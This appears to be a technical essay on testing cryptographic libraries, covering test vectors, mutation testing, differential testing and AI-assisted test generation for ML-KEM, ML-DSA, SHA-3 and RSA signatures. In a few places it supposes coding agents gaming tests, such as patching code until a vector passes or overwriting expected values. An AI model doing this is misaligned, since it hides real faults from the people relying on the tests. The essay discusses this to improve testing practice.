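There are only 128 possible values of t. For each one, the attacker solves the two equations for k and d, then checks whether d matches the public key. Bleichenbacher said he had extracted a private key from one faulty signature made by elliptic and one correct signature made by another library. He pointed out that a user could produce such a pair by accident, by signing the same message before and after updating to a corrected version. He advised users to switch to another library and probably to revoke their old keys.

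The sources disagree about whether the original bug still exists. GitLab's *CVE-2024-48948* (2024) lists versions before 6.6.0 as affected, while Snyk's *Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature Affecting elliptic package, versions* (2024) lists no fixed version. Trail of Bits still called the bug unfixed in November 2025. A user in Bleichenbacher's thread found that version 6.6.1 passed Snyk's example, but Bleichenbacher had other cases that still failed. Most likely, the maintainers fixed the published case but left the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The key exposure has a separate entry, NVD's *CVE-2025-14505 Detail*, published in January 2026, which covers every version up to 6.6.1.

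A failed test vector can be the first sign of a larger problem, so a programmer who fixes the bug should look for other calls to the same function. Trail of Bits also recommends running the vectors automatically after every code change.

Bleichenbacher warned that his test vectors covered little of the elliptic library, because they did not explore the many hash formats it accepts. Averlon's *GHSA-vjh7-7g9h-fjfh* describes a critical bug of this kind, in which an attacker could extract the private key after the library signed a malformed input, such as a text string where it expected bytes.

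### Crucible: the same approach for ML-KEM and ML-DSA

In March 2026, Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code, released a test suite based on mistakes found in such audits, including some in libcrux, a formally verified library. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* reports the results. The suite has 78 tests for ML-KEM and 51 for ML-DSA. Each test's label gives the bug type, the relevant part of the standard and any audit finding behind it.

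For each library, the company wrote a small harness that receives a function call as a line of JSON, passes it to the library and returns the answer. It wrote harnesses for 15 implementations in five programming languages, including a reference implementation of its own, and ran 1,296 tests in total. The ML-KEM results for the others were:

| Implementation | Passed | Failed | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
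| libcrux, Kyber-K2SO | 54 each | 0 | 24 |
| AWS-LC, CIRCL, liboqs, wolfCrypt | 33 each | 0 | 45 |
| Go standard library | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| mlkem-native, itzmeanjan | 21 each | 0 | 45 |
| Bouncy Castle | 25 | 2 | 45 |
| pq-crystals, PQClean | 19 each | 2 each | 45 |
| pqcrypto | 21 | 6 | 45 |

Some rows add up to less than 78 because Symbolic Software left out errors from harnesses that supported only one size of ML-KEM.

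The failures came from two gaps. One was that three implementations (pq-crystals, PQClean and pqcrypto) did not check the numbers in the encapsulation key. ML-KEM works modulo q = 3329, so each number should be between 0 and 3328, but the 12 bits that store it can hold values up to 4095. The standard requires the code to decode the numbers, reduce them modulo q, encode them again and compare the result with the original key. Crucible tests this with a key that contains 3329, which reduces to 0. The re-encoded key then differs from the original, so the code must reject it, but all three implementations accepted it.

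The value 3329 is well chosen because it is the smallest that the code must reject. Code that mistakenly rejects only values greater than 3329 would pass a test with 3330 but fail this one.

Symbolic Software classed the gap as a failure to follow the standard, not as a vulnerability. Its main consequence is that two libraries might treat the same bad key differently and arrive at different shared secrets. The algorithm's designers wrote the pq-crystals code before the final standard added the check, so a tester who relied on that code for expected verdicts would record "accept" for a key that the standard forbids. The three failures are not independent, since pqcrypto is a wrapper around PQClean.

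The other gap was in Bouncy Castle, a Java library, which accepted private keys of any length. Crucible gave it an ML-KEM-768 key of 2,399 bytes instead of 2,400, and it decapsulated anyway. The missing byte belongs to z, the secret that ML-KEM uses to compute its output for invalid ciphertexts. An attacker would not normally control a private key, but a damaged key file should cause an error rather than a wrong result.

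Symbolic Software concluded that the other implementations had passed "every test". They passed every test that ran and counted, which for most was fewer than half of the 78. The skipped tests call internal functions that most libraries don't expose to outside programs, such as those for random sampling and for the *number-theoretic transform*, a fast way to multiply polynomials. A gross error in one of these functions would usually change the final output, and NIST's vectors would catch it. They might miss a rare error inside the algorithm, which is the kind the company set out to find. The results are good evidence that popular libraries check their inputs, but weaker evidence that their internal arithmetic is correct.

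The company also has an interest in the outcome because it wrote and maintains Kyber-K2SO, which passed all 54 tests it ran. Only one other outside library in the ML-KEM table ran as many. The company discloses its connection to Kyber-K2SO in its list of implementations, and the suite is open source, so others can repeat the tests.

### Instructions for coding agents

Trail of Bits' *wycheproof* is a *skill*, a set of written instructions for using Wycheproof that Claude Code can load when it works on cryptographic code. It tells the agent to download the vectors, pick the file for the algorithm, write a harness for valid and invalid cases, and run the tests after each change. It also warns that the vectors suit only established algorithms and recommends other tools for timing leaks and for bugs nobody has seen before.

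The skill's sample code contains two mistakes. The instructions say to treat "acceptable" results as warnings worth investigating, but the JavaScript example has no branch for them, so those tests pass whatever the code does. The Python example for AES-GCM, a cipher that also detects tampering, uses the InvalidTag error type without importing it, so it would report a failure whenever a library correctly rejected an altered message. An agent would probably notice the Python mistake because the tests would fail, but it could easily copy the JavaScript mistake without noticing.

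Trail of Bits presents the elliptic bugs as a case study but reports no measurements of whether agents write better code with the skill. The case study shows that the vectors can find bugs when a person investigates each failure, but an agent might instead change the code just enough to make the failing vector pass. A researcher could measure the benefit by giving the same programming tasks to agents with and without the skill, then testing both sets of programs on vectors that neither group had seen.

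## How much a set of vectors covers

Wycheproof and Crucible test for mistakes that somebody has already made. To find a fault that nobody has anticipated, a tester often has to run many inputs and hope that one of them triggers it. The number of inputs needed depends on how rare the trigger is.

### The chance of reaching a rare fault

Suppose a fault appears on a random input with probability p. One test misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one test reaches the fault is therefore

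1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When p is small, a 99% chance takes about 4.6/p tests:

| Chance per input | 25 tests | 10,000 tests | 300,000 tests | Tests for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁸ (1 in 256) | 9% | almost 100% | almost 100% | about 1,200 |
| 2⁻¹⁶ (1 in 65,536) | 0.04% | 14% | 99% | about 300,000 |
| 2⁻³² (1 in 4.3 billion) | almost 0 | 0.0002% | 0.007% | about 20 billion |

Go's standard library runs 10,000 random ML-KEM tests in a couple of seconds. At that speed, 20 billion would take about a month and a half.

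The formula also limits how common an undetected fault can be. If a million random tests all pass, a tester can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than about three random inputs in a million. This assumes that the tests can reach the fault. If every test message is 32 bytes long, p is zero for a fault that affects only long messages, and more tests of that length won't find it.

In *Accumulated Test Vectors*, Valsorda argues that designers should ideally make a special case either common enough for ordinary tests to reach (more than once in 2¹⁶ random inputs) or so rare that nobody will ever reach it (a probability below 2⁻¹²⁰). For cases between these limits, a tester can search for a triggering input by brute force if the probability is above about 2⁻⁴⁰.

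ML-KEM has a case near that limit. Part of the public key is a short seed, which the code expands with SHAKE128, a hash function that can produce output of any length. The code splits the output into 12-bit numbers and throws away those above 3,328 until it has 256 of them. This takes about 473 bytes on average, with no fixed maximum. For the vectors announced in *ML-KEM negative, intermediate, and edge case test vectors* (2023), Valsorda found a seed that needs 575 bytes, which happens with probability 2⁻³⁸. Sophie Schmieg of Google replied that she had used more computers and reached 591 bytes after about 2⁴⁴ SHAKE calls.

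Bernstein objected in the same thread that an attacker can always search further than the tester. An implementer might store the SHAKE output in a fixed-size buffer and enlarge the buffer only until the available tests pass. An attacker could then look for a public key that needs more output than the buffer holds. Software encapsulating to that key would read past the end of the buffer, perhaps into passwords or keys, and the ciphertext would leak them. Bernstein suggested testing with a fake version of SHAKE that makes the code keep reading for as long as the tester likes.

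Schmieg answered that most implementers would naturally write a loop with no fixed limit. She also worried that a replaceable hash function would be dangerous if it could be replaced outside tests. Her point about the loop is reasonable for a programmer who reads the standard, but it is less reassuring for a coding agent that adjusts its code until the tests pass, since that is how Bernstein's bug would arise.

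### A million tests and one stored hash

A computer can run a million tests with little compute, but storing all their expected values takes a lot of space. The ML-KEM-768 outputs in the test below come to 2,336 bytes per test, so the values for 10,000 tests fill tens of megabytes and those for a million fill more than a gigabyte. Valsorda's solution is an *accumulated test vector*. The test generates its inputs from a fixed starting point, feeds all the outputs into a hash function and compares only the final hash with a stored value.

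His ML-KEM-768 recipe uses SHAKE128 twice, once to supply the inputs (r) and once to collect the outputs (a):

```
r = SHAKE128 of an empty input
a = a new SHAKE128
repeat 10,000 times:
    d, z = next 64 bytes from r
    ek, dk = KeyGen(d, z)
    add ek to a
    m = next 32 bytes from r
    c, K = Encaps(ek, m)
    add c and K to a
    check that Decaps(dk, c) = K
    c2 = next 1,088 bytes from r
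    add Decaps(dk, c2) to a
output the first 16 bytes of a
```

Correct code outputs `8a518cc63da366322a8e7a818c7a0d63`. One wrong bit in any of the 40,000 collected values would almost certainly change this result. The recipe would catch both of the ML-KEM faults described earlier, because leaving out the noise changes c, and replacing z with zeros changes the secret the code returns for the invalid ciphertext c2.

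Go's developers run 100 rounds for a quick check, 10,000 by default and a million on demand, and they store only three hashes. Implementers in other languages can use the same hashes, because SHAKE128 is widely available.

A tester can also use the method to work through inputs systematically. ML-DSA does its arithmetic on numbers from 0 to 8,380,416, so Go's tests run each low-level function that takes one such number on every possible input, which leaves no rare case untested in those functions. Doing the same for a function of two such numbers is impractical because it has about 70 trillion possible inputs.

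Another of Go's tests covers cSHAKE128, a version of SHAKE128 that takes two extra strings. It tries every pair of string lengths from 0 to 200 bytes, with message lengths below, at and above the block size, for a total of 121,203 combinations. Valsorda wrote it to catch a specific bug, and it soon caught an unrelated one when he reorganised the code.

The main drawback is that a failure doesn't show its cause. The programmer doesn't learn which of the 10,000 rounds went wrong, and a mistake in the loop looks the same as a mistake in ML-KEM. Valsorda considers this acceptable because programmers can check intermediate values while they first write the code, and when a later test fails they usually know what they just changed. With a second working implementation, they could also print both programs' running hashes and find the first round where they differ.

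The recipe never supplies an invalid public key, so it doesn't replace negative tests. Valsorda's separate set of invalid ML-KEM keys covers every forbidden number from 3,329 to 4,095 and every position in the key.

### Why line coverage says little about constant-time code

Programmers often judge a test suite by its *line coverage*, the share of lines of code that run during the tests. This works badly for cryptography because most cryptographic code is *constant-time*, meaning it executes the same instructions whatever the input. Programmers write it this way because an attacker can learn about the key by timing a program that takes longer for some keys than for others.

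In subtraction modulo 17, 5 − 3 is 2, but 3 − 5 gives −2, so the code has to add 17 to get 15. Ordinary code would add 17 only when the result is negative, but constant-time code always computes both a − b and a − b + 17, then keeps one. If a is larger than b in every test, the code always discards the second value. It could then add 16 instead of 17 and still pass every test with 100% line coverage.

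In *Go Assembly Mutation Testing*, Valsorda describes a real bug of this kind. In 2017, a colleague at Cloudflare found a valid certificate that Go rejected. The fault was in a subtraction for the elliptic curve P-256, hand-written in assembly, the language of individual processor instructions. P-256 uses 256-bit numbers, which the code handles in 64-bit pieces, passing a carry from one piece to the next. The code mishandled one carry that random inputs produce about once in 2³² times. Every test had run the faulty instruction without producing that carry. Valsorda and Sean Devlin later showed that an attacker could use the bug to recover private keys.

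### Breaking the code on purpose

*Mutation testing* measures how well a test suite detects faults by introducing some. A tool makes a small change to the program, creating a *mutant*, and runs the tests. If a test fails, it has "killed" the mutant. If all the tests pass, they don't check whatever the tool changed.

Valsorda built a prototype for Go's assembly code, intended for version 1.26. It changes only the instructions whose result depends on a carry or a similar flag, and gives each of them a fixed behaviour:

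| Original instruction | First mutation | Second mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and the carry | Ignore the carry | Always add 1 |
| Subtract, with a borrow if needed | Never borrow | Always borrow |
| Keep one of two values | Always keep the first | Always keep the second |

If the tests still pass when the code ignores a carry, no test depends on that carry being 1. The tool makes such changes, called mutations, inside the assembler, the program that translates assembly into machine code. It checks that the mutated code compiles, then runs the quick tests, and runs the slow ones only if the quick ones pass. A mutation must not disturb anything else in the processor, because a test that failed for an unrelated reason would make the suite look better than it is.

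Valsorda first tried the prototype on the P-256 code for ARM processors. It found several untested instructions, including some in the function for subtraction, the operation that had failed on Intel processors in 2017. The raw log, which he posted on GitHub (FiloSottile, 2025), includes an addition where the tests passed whether the code ignored the carry or always added 1. No test can have depended on the result of that addition, probably because later instructions discarded it.

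Finding such a gap is easier than closing it. To test a carry that occurs with probability 2⁻³² deep inside a function, a programmer has to work backwards to an input that produces it. Valsorda concluded that the P-256 code should be split into smaller functions that are easier to test. In his talk *The 2025 Go Cryptography State of the Union*, Valsorda (2025) explained that any surviving mutant would make an extra test fail, so whoever proposed the code would have to write the missing test.

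*From FIPS to FPGA with LLM Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used mutation testing on hardware that AI agents had designed. The agents adapted a circuit for ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 to a new programmable chip and wrote tests for it. The finished circuit's interface could handle 85 of NIST's 285 test cases. The circuit gave the right answer for all 85, and for 484 further ML-DSA cases.

The agents had to check their tests against mutants they had written themselves. For the software that controls the chip, the tests killed all 402 mutants. This figure means little, because the rules required the agents to rework each test until it killed every mutant. The researchers therefore used a tool to create 399 mutants by making random one-bit changes to three parts of the circuit. The existing tests killed 303 of them, or 76%.

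Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. Of the 96 survivors, the researchers proved that 19 were equivalent to the original and 22 were not, but couldn't settle the other 55. The tests killed between 80% (303 of 380) and 93% (303 of 325) of the mutants that changed the circuit's behaviour, depending on how many of those 55 changed it.

The surviving mutants also showed that none of the decapsulation tests in the experiment exercised implicit rejection, ML-KEM's response to an invalid ciphertext. An agent wrote five new tests in under two hours, taking the expected values from the specification. On a new set of random mutants, two of these tests raised the share killed in decapsulation from 48% to 74%. The agent knew the random seed behind the new set, which weakens the result a little. A larger limitation is that several of the real flaws in the design were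 missing checks, which one-bit changes don't resemble.

Counting errors can also inflate the score. *GateTruth* (2026), which audits tests for hardware-design tasks, includes a correction to its own figures. Its program had counted 96 of the 1,245 mutants as killed when they had failed to compile. The program had also never checked that the unaltered design passed the hidden tests. If the test files had been missing, every mutant would have failed and the score would have been 100%. A tester should first check that the unaltered code passes, and should leave out mutants that don't compile.

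### A fault that needed 4 GiB and two calls

Mutation testing can only expose gaps in the tests for code that somebody thought to mutate, and random tests can only reach the kinds of input their generator produces. An implementation of the SHA-3 hash functions had a serious bug for more than eleven years because nobody tested the message lengths that triggered it.

SHA-3 is based on Keccak, which won a NIST competition. In January 2011, Keccak's designers submitted code with a bug now listed as CVE-2022-37454. Python and PHP later included code from the same team with the same mistake. *How the SHA-3 Buffer Overflow Was Found using KLEE* (Mouha, 2024) gives the bug's severity as 9.8 out of 10.

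A hash function processes a message in blocks, which are 136 bytes long in SHA3-256. The bug appears when a program passes a short piece of the message and then one of almost 4 GiB (2³² bytes):

1. The program passes 1 byte, which the code stores until it has a full block.
2. The program passes 2³² − 1 more bytes. The code adds the two lengths to see whether they exceed one block.
3. The sum is 2³², which is too large for the 32-bit number that should hold it, so the number returns to 0.
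4. Because 0 is less than 136, the code treats the whole piece as part of one block and XORs nearly 4 GiB of data into memory meant for 200 bytes.

This is a *buffer overflow*, which may let an attacker who chooses the data take control of the program. The hash can also be wrong. If the first 4 GiB are all zeros and the program doesn't crash, a message has the same hash with or without them.

NIST's tests could not have caught the Keccak bug. For years, the longest message in its hash tests was 65,535 bits, or about 8 kilobytes. NIST added a test with very large messages after researchers found that 11 of the 12 hash functions in Apple's CoreCrypto library went into an endless loop on inputs of 4 GiB or more. But that test supplies the whole message in a single call, which the Keccak code handles correctly.

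Random lengths would not have helped much either. After a first piece that leaves k bytes in the buffer, only the k lengths just below 2³² trigger the overflow. Since k is at most 135, a second piece of random length up to 4 GiB has less than one chance in 30 million of triggering it. An input that does trigger it runs in two or three seconds on a laptop, so the test would have been practical. A tester should choose lengths deliberately, on both sides of a block boundary and of limits such as 2³², and split the same message in different ways. The discoverers proposed a new type of ACVP test that lists the pieces of a message in order. Such a test would also catch faults like the one in libgcrypt's Whirlpool, which appeared only when a program passed the message in chunks.

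Mouha found the overflow by analysing the code. *Exploring Formal Methods for Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations* (Mouha, 2023) describes a method that deletes certain lines and then uses KLEE, a program-analysis tool, to try to prove that the shortened code behaves the same as the original.

### Testing without stored answers

Some checks on a hash function need no expected value. Mouha, Raunak and colleagues (2017), in *Finding Bugs in Cryptographic Hash Function Implementations*, tested whether the hash changes when the message changes, and whether it stays the same when the message is split or when only data after its end changes. These checks helped reveal bugs in 41 of the 86 reference implementations from the SHA-3 competition. They can miss wrong outputs, because a hash function with one wrong constant can still pass all of them.

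In *differential testing*, the tester runs several implementations on the same inputs and investigates every difference in their outputs. Nobody needs to prepare expected values, so only computing time limits the number of tests. Cryptofuzz, a tool that *CryptoScope* (2025) describes, compares cryptographic libraries this way and can also detect memory errors.

When two libraries disagree, at least one of them is usually wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Even a result that most libraries agree on may be wrong, so somebody has to read the standard, which may itself be unclear. Agreement is weaker evidence if the libraries share code or a misreading of the standard. Valsorda had trouble with a cSHAKE test for strings longer than 512 MiB, whose length in bits doesn't fit in 32 bits, because the first implementation he used for comparison also had a bug.

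### Test inputs from a language model

Differential testing still needs inputs on which the libraries might disagree. Kozyreva and Hoque (2026), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Aiding Compliance Testing of PKCS#1-v1.5*, used a language model to help produce them. PKCS#1 v1.5 is a widely used format for signatures with the RSA algorithm. To verify a signature, the code raises it to a public power, modulo a large number, and should get

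00 ‖ 01 ‖ FF FF … FF ‖ 00 ‖ T

where T contains the name of the hash function and the hash of the message. With a 2,048-bit key, the whole string is 256 bytes long. If the hash function is SHA-256, T usually takes 51 bytes, which leaves 202 bytes of FF as padding.

Code that checks this format loosely can let an attacker forge signatures. If the public exponent is 3 and the code ignores anything after T, the attacker can use very little padding and look for a number whose cube begins with the right bytes. Such a number is easy to find without the private key because the remaining bytes can be anything.

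Kozyreva and Hoque wrote the format by hand as a grammar with 20 rules and 8 constraints, such as the minimum length of the padding. A program then altered the grammar, for instance by removing a field, swapping two values or reversing a constraint. This resembles mutation testing, but it changes the specification to produce unusual inputs. The program made 1,500 altered grammars in 24 hours. For each, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano wrote a Python script to generate 20 inputs, which gave 30,000 tests for 48 implementations.

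The oracle was Morpheus, an earlier tool with a formally verified rule for accepting or rejecting a signature. A library failed if it accepted an input that Morpheus rejected. The tests reproduced 10 of the 13 types of fault that Morpheus had found before, including all five that could allow forgery. They also revealed a new fault in LibTomCrypt 1.18.2, which accepted a string without the first 00 byte. CryptX did the same, but only because it uses LibTomCrypt. Kozyreva and Hoque did not show that an attacker could exploit this.

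The scripts were much less reliable than these results suggest. After some repairs, 1,497 of the 1,500 ran, but only 262 (17.5%) did what the altered grammar required:

| What the script did | Scripts |
|---|---|
| Followed the altered grammar correctly | 262 |
| Made the change but got the padding length wrong | 402 |
| Followed only part of a grammar that contradicted itself | 440 |
| Followed only part of the grammar for no clear reason | 270 |
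| Produced random strings | 106 |
| Ignored the change | 17 |
| Never ran | 3 |

The model was not at fault for the 440 contradictory grammars, since nobody could have followed them fully. Excluding those grammars, about one script in four was still correct. Nearly all the faulty scripts produced varied outputs, so a quick look would not have revealed the problem. Kozyreva and Hoque attribute all three known faults that the tests missed to the model's mistakes. One of these faults was accepting fewer than 8 bytes of padding, where the model had to follow a reversed constraint.

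The method worked despite these mistakes because the model never decided which inputs were valid. A bad script wasted 20 tests, but it couldn't make a verdict wrong. If the model had also supplied the verdicts, its errors could have hidden real faults or reported faults that didn't exist.

The method may not have needed a language model. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one would probably follow the grammars better. But an ordinary program can remove a byte or add one at the end without mistakes, and the study did not compare the model with such a program. The three operations that altered constraints, where a model might have been more useful, led to no findings.

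## Where the expected values come from

Most testers have no formally verified oracle like Morpheus and take expected values from a file or from other code. They can't tell whether a value is right by looking at it, but they can find out how it was produced and consider whether the same mistake could have affected both the value and the code under test.

### Five sources and the mistakes they can share

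| Source of the expected value | Mistakes it could share with the code under test |
|---|---|
| Vectors from a standards body | Few, but they may belong to a different version of the algorithm |
| The designers' reference code | Any mistake the implementer copied from it, and any difference from the final standard |
| Another library | Bugs that both libraries inherited, and the same misreading of an unclear standard |
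| The implementer's own code | All of them |
| An AI system | Its misreadings of the standard, if the same or a similar model also wrote the code |

The designers' own code is a convenient source because it can produce an expected value for any input. Valsorda notes that the reference implementation of ML-KEM comes with a program that writes out 10,000 known-answer tests. But Mouha and colleagues found bugs in the reference code for the SHA-3 competition. An implementer who translates reference code line by line may copy a bug, and the expected values generated by that code will then match the new program's wrong output.

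Expected values taken from the implementer's own code are legitimate only for detecting whether a later change has altered the code's behaviour. They are not evidence that the behaviour was correct when the values were stored.

Where an expected value came from is separate from who can change the file that holds it. NIST's vectors have an independent origin, but a coding agent with write access to their folder could replace an expected value with its own output. If an agent runs the faulty ChaCha20 quarter round and a programmer saves the output as the expected value, that value is wrong even if the agent cannot open the file to change it.

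### NIST's ML-KEM vectors on three libraries

Frost's replay of August 2026 used noble 0.7.0 (written in TypeScript), liboqs 0.16.0 (written in C) and the standard library of Go 1.26.4. He fixed these versions and all the other inputs so that others could repeat the experiment exactly. NIST's four files came from one commit (a saved state of the repository) dated 31 July 2026, whose identifier begins a7f283cd. He recorded the SHA-256 hash, or *digest*, of each download, and the preparation stops if a file no longer matches. A matching digest shows only that a file hasn't changed since Frost chose it, so the values in it could still be wrong.

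NIST's files contain 240 cases, and each library could run the following number of them:

| Operation | Cases | noble | liboqs | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key generation | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Encapsulation | 75 | 75 | 75 | 50 |
| Decapsulation | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Check of a public key | 30 | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Check of a private key | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 240 | 70 |

Frost ran everything three times and kept a record of every case, which makes 3 × 3 × 240 = 2,160 records. Of these, 1,650 matched NIST's answers, 510 were unsupported, and none failed. The three runs used the same inputs, so they show that the results are stable but add no coverage, which leaves 550 different comparisons.

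All the unsupported cases came from Go, which had 170 per run. Of these, 80 used ML-KEM-512, the smallest size, which Go doesn't offer. The other 90 needed private keys in the full format, which Go's public functions neither accept nor return. Frost could have written code to convert the keys, but then he would have been testing his own code along with Go's.

If Frost had left the unsupported cases out of the count, Go's result would have been 70 out of 70, and a reader would not have known that no decapsulation test had run. Leaving cases out also makes it easy to hide failures, because a tester can decide after a crash that the library never supported that operation. Frost prevented this by listing each library's supported cases before the run and counting a crash in any of them as an error.

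Frost was equally strict about negative tests. When a test supplies an invalid key, the library should reject it, but a harness that treats every error as a rejection would record a crash as a pass. He therefore accepted only particular signals as rejections, such as noble's message about a "wrong publicKey modulus". This worked less well for liboqs, which returns −1 for many kinds of failure, and he concedes that an unrelated failure inside the library could have looked like a correct rejection.

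A faulty harness that passes everything would also have reported 1,650 matches, so Frost added three controls that had to go wrong:

- He changed the first byte of one expected ciphertext. The harness reported 239 passes and one failure.
- He reversed one expected verdict on a public key, again with 239 passes and one failure.
- He gave the harness a garbled reply. It recorded one error and no verdict.

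The controls show that the harness detects a wrong byte, a wrong verdict and a broken reply, but not that NIST's inputs would expose any particular bug in a library.

Frost used NIST's sample files but not its server or an accredited laboratory, so he does not claim that the libraries are certified. He also does not claim that they are fully independent. liboqs takes its ML-KEM code from another project, mlkem-native, and Go's code developed from an earlier package, mlkem768. All three libraries follow the same standard, and their developers had access to the same public test material. Frost also wrote the harness and interpreted the results himself, and nobody else had repeated the experiment when he published it.

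He warns that an error in NIST's files would affect all three libraries. But such an error would probably have made the same case fail in every library that ran it. It could have stayed hidden only if the libraries contained the same error or their developers had adjusted the code to fit the file. The matches are therefore some evidence that both the vectors and the libraries are correct.

### Correct answers for a different version

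Expected values can be correct for one version of an algorithm and wrong for the next. ML-KEM began as Kyber, a candidate in NIST's post-quantum competition. Kyber-768 and ML-KEM-768 produce keys, ciphertexts and shared secrets of the same lengths, but the bytes differ. To generate a key pair, Kyber hashes the seed d on its own, while ML-KEM hashes d followed by one byte that depends on the parameter set (3 for ML-KEM-768), so the same seed gives different keys. Kyber also puts its shared secret through a further hash that includes the ciphertext, a step ML-KEM omits.

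A program that follows the older version passes Kyber's vectors and every round-trip test, but it can't agree on a secret with a program that follows the final standard. Frost therefore warns that a result for a Kyber version does not automatically apply to ML-KEM. Even vectors made from NIST's 2023 draft are out of date, because NIST added the extra byte only in the final text of August 2024. AI systems may be especially prone to mixing up the versions, since much of the public code they learned from predates the final text.

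Test vectors labeled "SHA-3" can come from a different function, the original Keccak. When NIST turned Keccak into a standard, it added two bits to the end of every message before the padding. In most programs, this changes a single byte from 01 to 06, and every hash comes out differently. For an empty message, the original Keccak with a 256-bit output gives a hash that begins c5d24601, while SHA3-256 gives one that begins a7ffc6f8. The cryptocurrency Ethereum still uses the original version, and some software calls it "SHA-3". Correct SHA3-256 code fails every test against vectors from such software. A coding agent could make the tests pass by changing 06 back to 01, but the code would then no longer compute SHA3-256.

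A tester can often recognise a version mismatch because even the simplest case fails, whereas most cases still pass when the fault is a rare arithmetic bug. Storing the version of the standard next to the vectors also helps.

Official test material can also contain mistakes, such as the typo in NIST's pseudocode for the Triple DES Monte Carlo test. Another library may be wrong too, like the first one Valsorda used to check his cSHAKE test for very long strings. He doesn't say what the bug was, but two programs could make the same mistake on this test. cSHAKE hashes the string's length in bits along with its contents. If a program stored the length of a 512 MiB string, which is 2³² bits, in a 32-bit number, it would get 0. If both programs had done this, their outputs would have agreed, and Valsorda would have stored a wrong expected value.

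### A chip and a reference from the same assistant

An implementer can also write a second, simpler program and use its outputs as the expected values. Park, Kim and colleagues did this in *AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (2026) for a programmable chip that runs ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65. Claude Code wrote the circuit under an engineer's supervision and also maintained the Python programs that supplied the expected outputs.

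Whether such a reference helps depends on the type of mistake. One of ML-DSA's checks is that no number in a candidate signature is too large. The chip's memory took two clock cycles to deliver each number, but the circuit did not allow for this, so it decided whether to accept a candidate before the last one or two numbers had arrived. The design still passed all its known-answer tests and about 84,000 further checks.

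A later run with random messages produced a signature that failed verification. For that message, the circuit accepted the fifth candidate because it had not yet read the candidate's only oversized number. Correct code would have rejected that candidate and accepted the eighth. The Python program could not have had this bug because it doesn't wait for a memory chip, so it was a good oracle here even though the same assistant had worked on both the program and the circuit.

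Up to and including version 88 of the chip's firmware, the circuit and the Python programs that supplied the expected values both used the formats from the third round of NIST's competition. Version 88 passed all 779,945 checks, but because both sides used the old formats, those checks gave no evidence that the chip followed the final standard. The team converted both to the final formats for version 89, the last release, and repeated the tests.

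Judging by an entry in the team's bug list, the Python code also had a mistake. During key generation, ML-DSA hashes the public key and stores the result in the private key. The chip hashed a key of 1,952 bytes, the length in the standard, but the Python program had packed the same key into 3,104 bytes. The mistake came to light because the two programs differed. Comparing them would not have revealed it if Claude Code had used the longer packing in both.

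Park and colleagues argue that their method tests the finished circuit, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it. This is true for mistakes the reference doesn't share. When the same assistant works on both the circuit and the reference, the tester still has to check the reference against independent test vectors.

### Expected values made by AI

Perera, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM4PQC*, give a language model an even larger part in the testing. Their pipeline turns C code for post-quantum algorithms into hardware in three stages:

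1. GPT-5.2 finds a routine that takes up much of the running time, such as the number-theoretic transform, and extracts it from the designers' code. It also produces known-answer tests and a harness for the routine.
2. A second model (o3-mini in the experiments) rewrites the C code so that a conversion tool can process it. The pipeline compares the rewritten code's outputs with those of the reference C code.
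3. The tool converts the C code into a circuit. A simulation runs 1,000 test cases and compares the circuit with the rewritten C code.

The expected values appear to come from running C code, which is much safer than having a model write them down. If a model writes out a hash without running any program, it is probably either recalling a published vector or making the number up, and the two look alike. Similarly, when the pipeline needs a table of constants, the model writes a short program that runs the original code and prints the table.

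Perera and colleagues don't say whether the stored answers came from the designers' original program or from the routine that GPT-5.2 had extracted. If GPT-5.2 left out one reduction modulo q when it extracted a routine, the stored answers would expose the error only if they came from the original program. Otherwise they would contain the same error, and each later stage would reproduce it. The last comparison wouldn't catch it, because it only checks that the conversion tool translated the rewritten C code correctly.

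The pipeline succeeded in all ten runs for Kyber's number-theoretic transform and in four of ten for the random sampler in Falcon, a signature algorithm. These figures measure agreement with the pipeline's own tests. NIST's vectors can't test a single routine directly, because they cover whole operations such as key generation. A simple remedy would be to put the extracted routine back into the complete program and run NIST's vectors on that.

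A new algorithm has no official test vectors. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) describes how Saarinen and three doctoral students produced them for three new signature schemes. They made two versions of each scheme by prompting GPT and Claude Opus models for one to two weeks. The Python version is slow but easy to read, follows the scheme's paper closely and generates the test vectors. The Rust version is built for speed and has to reproduce them.

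This arrangement should catch most mistakes that come from making the code faster. It won't catch a misreading of the paper that both versions share. A person can look for one by comparing the Python code with the paper, which is a good reason to keep that code simple. Saarinen also finds it useful to have models from different vendors check each other, because "they have different training". He doesn't give error counts in his slides, though, or say which model wrote which version or whether the model that wrote the Rust code could see the Python code.

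### Do two programs from one model count as independent?

In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers separately write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, then ran all the versions on a million inputs. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

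On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, but if failures were independent, this would have happened on only about 115. It happened mainly because two of the launch conditions involve the smallest circle that contains three points, and many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from different vendors made this mistake in all three programming languages. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs, both failed on exactly the same inputs.

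Ron and colleagues still recommend using several versions. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. But by a simple count, 10,296 of those 11,844 groups contained at least two programs that never failed on their own, so the third program could not have changed the result.

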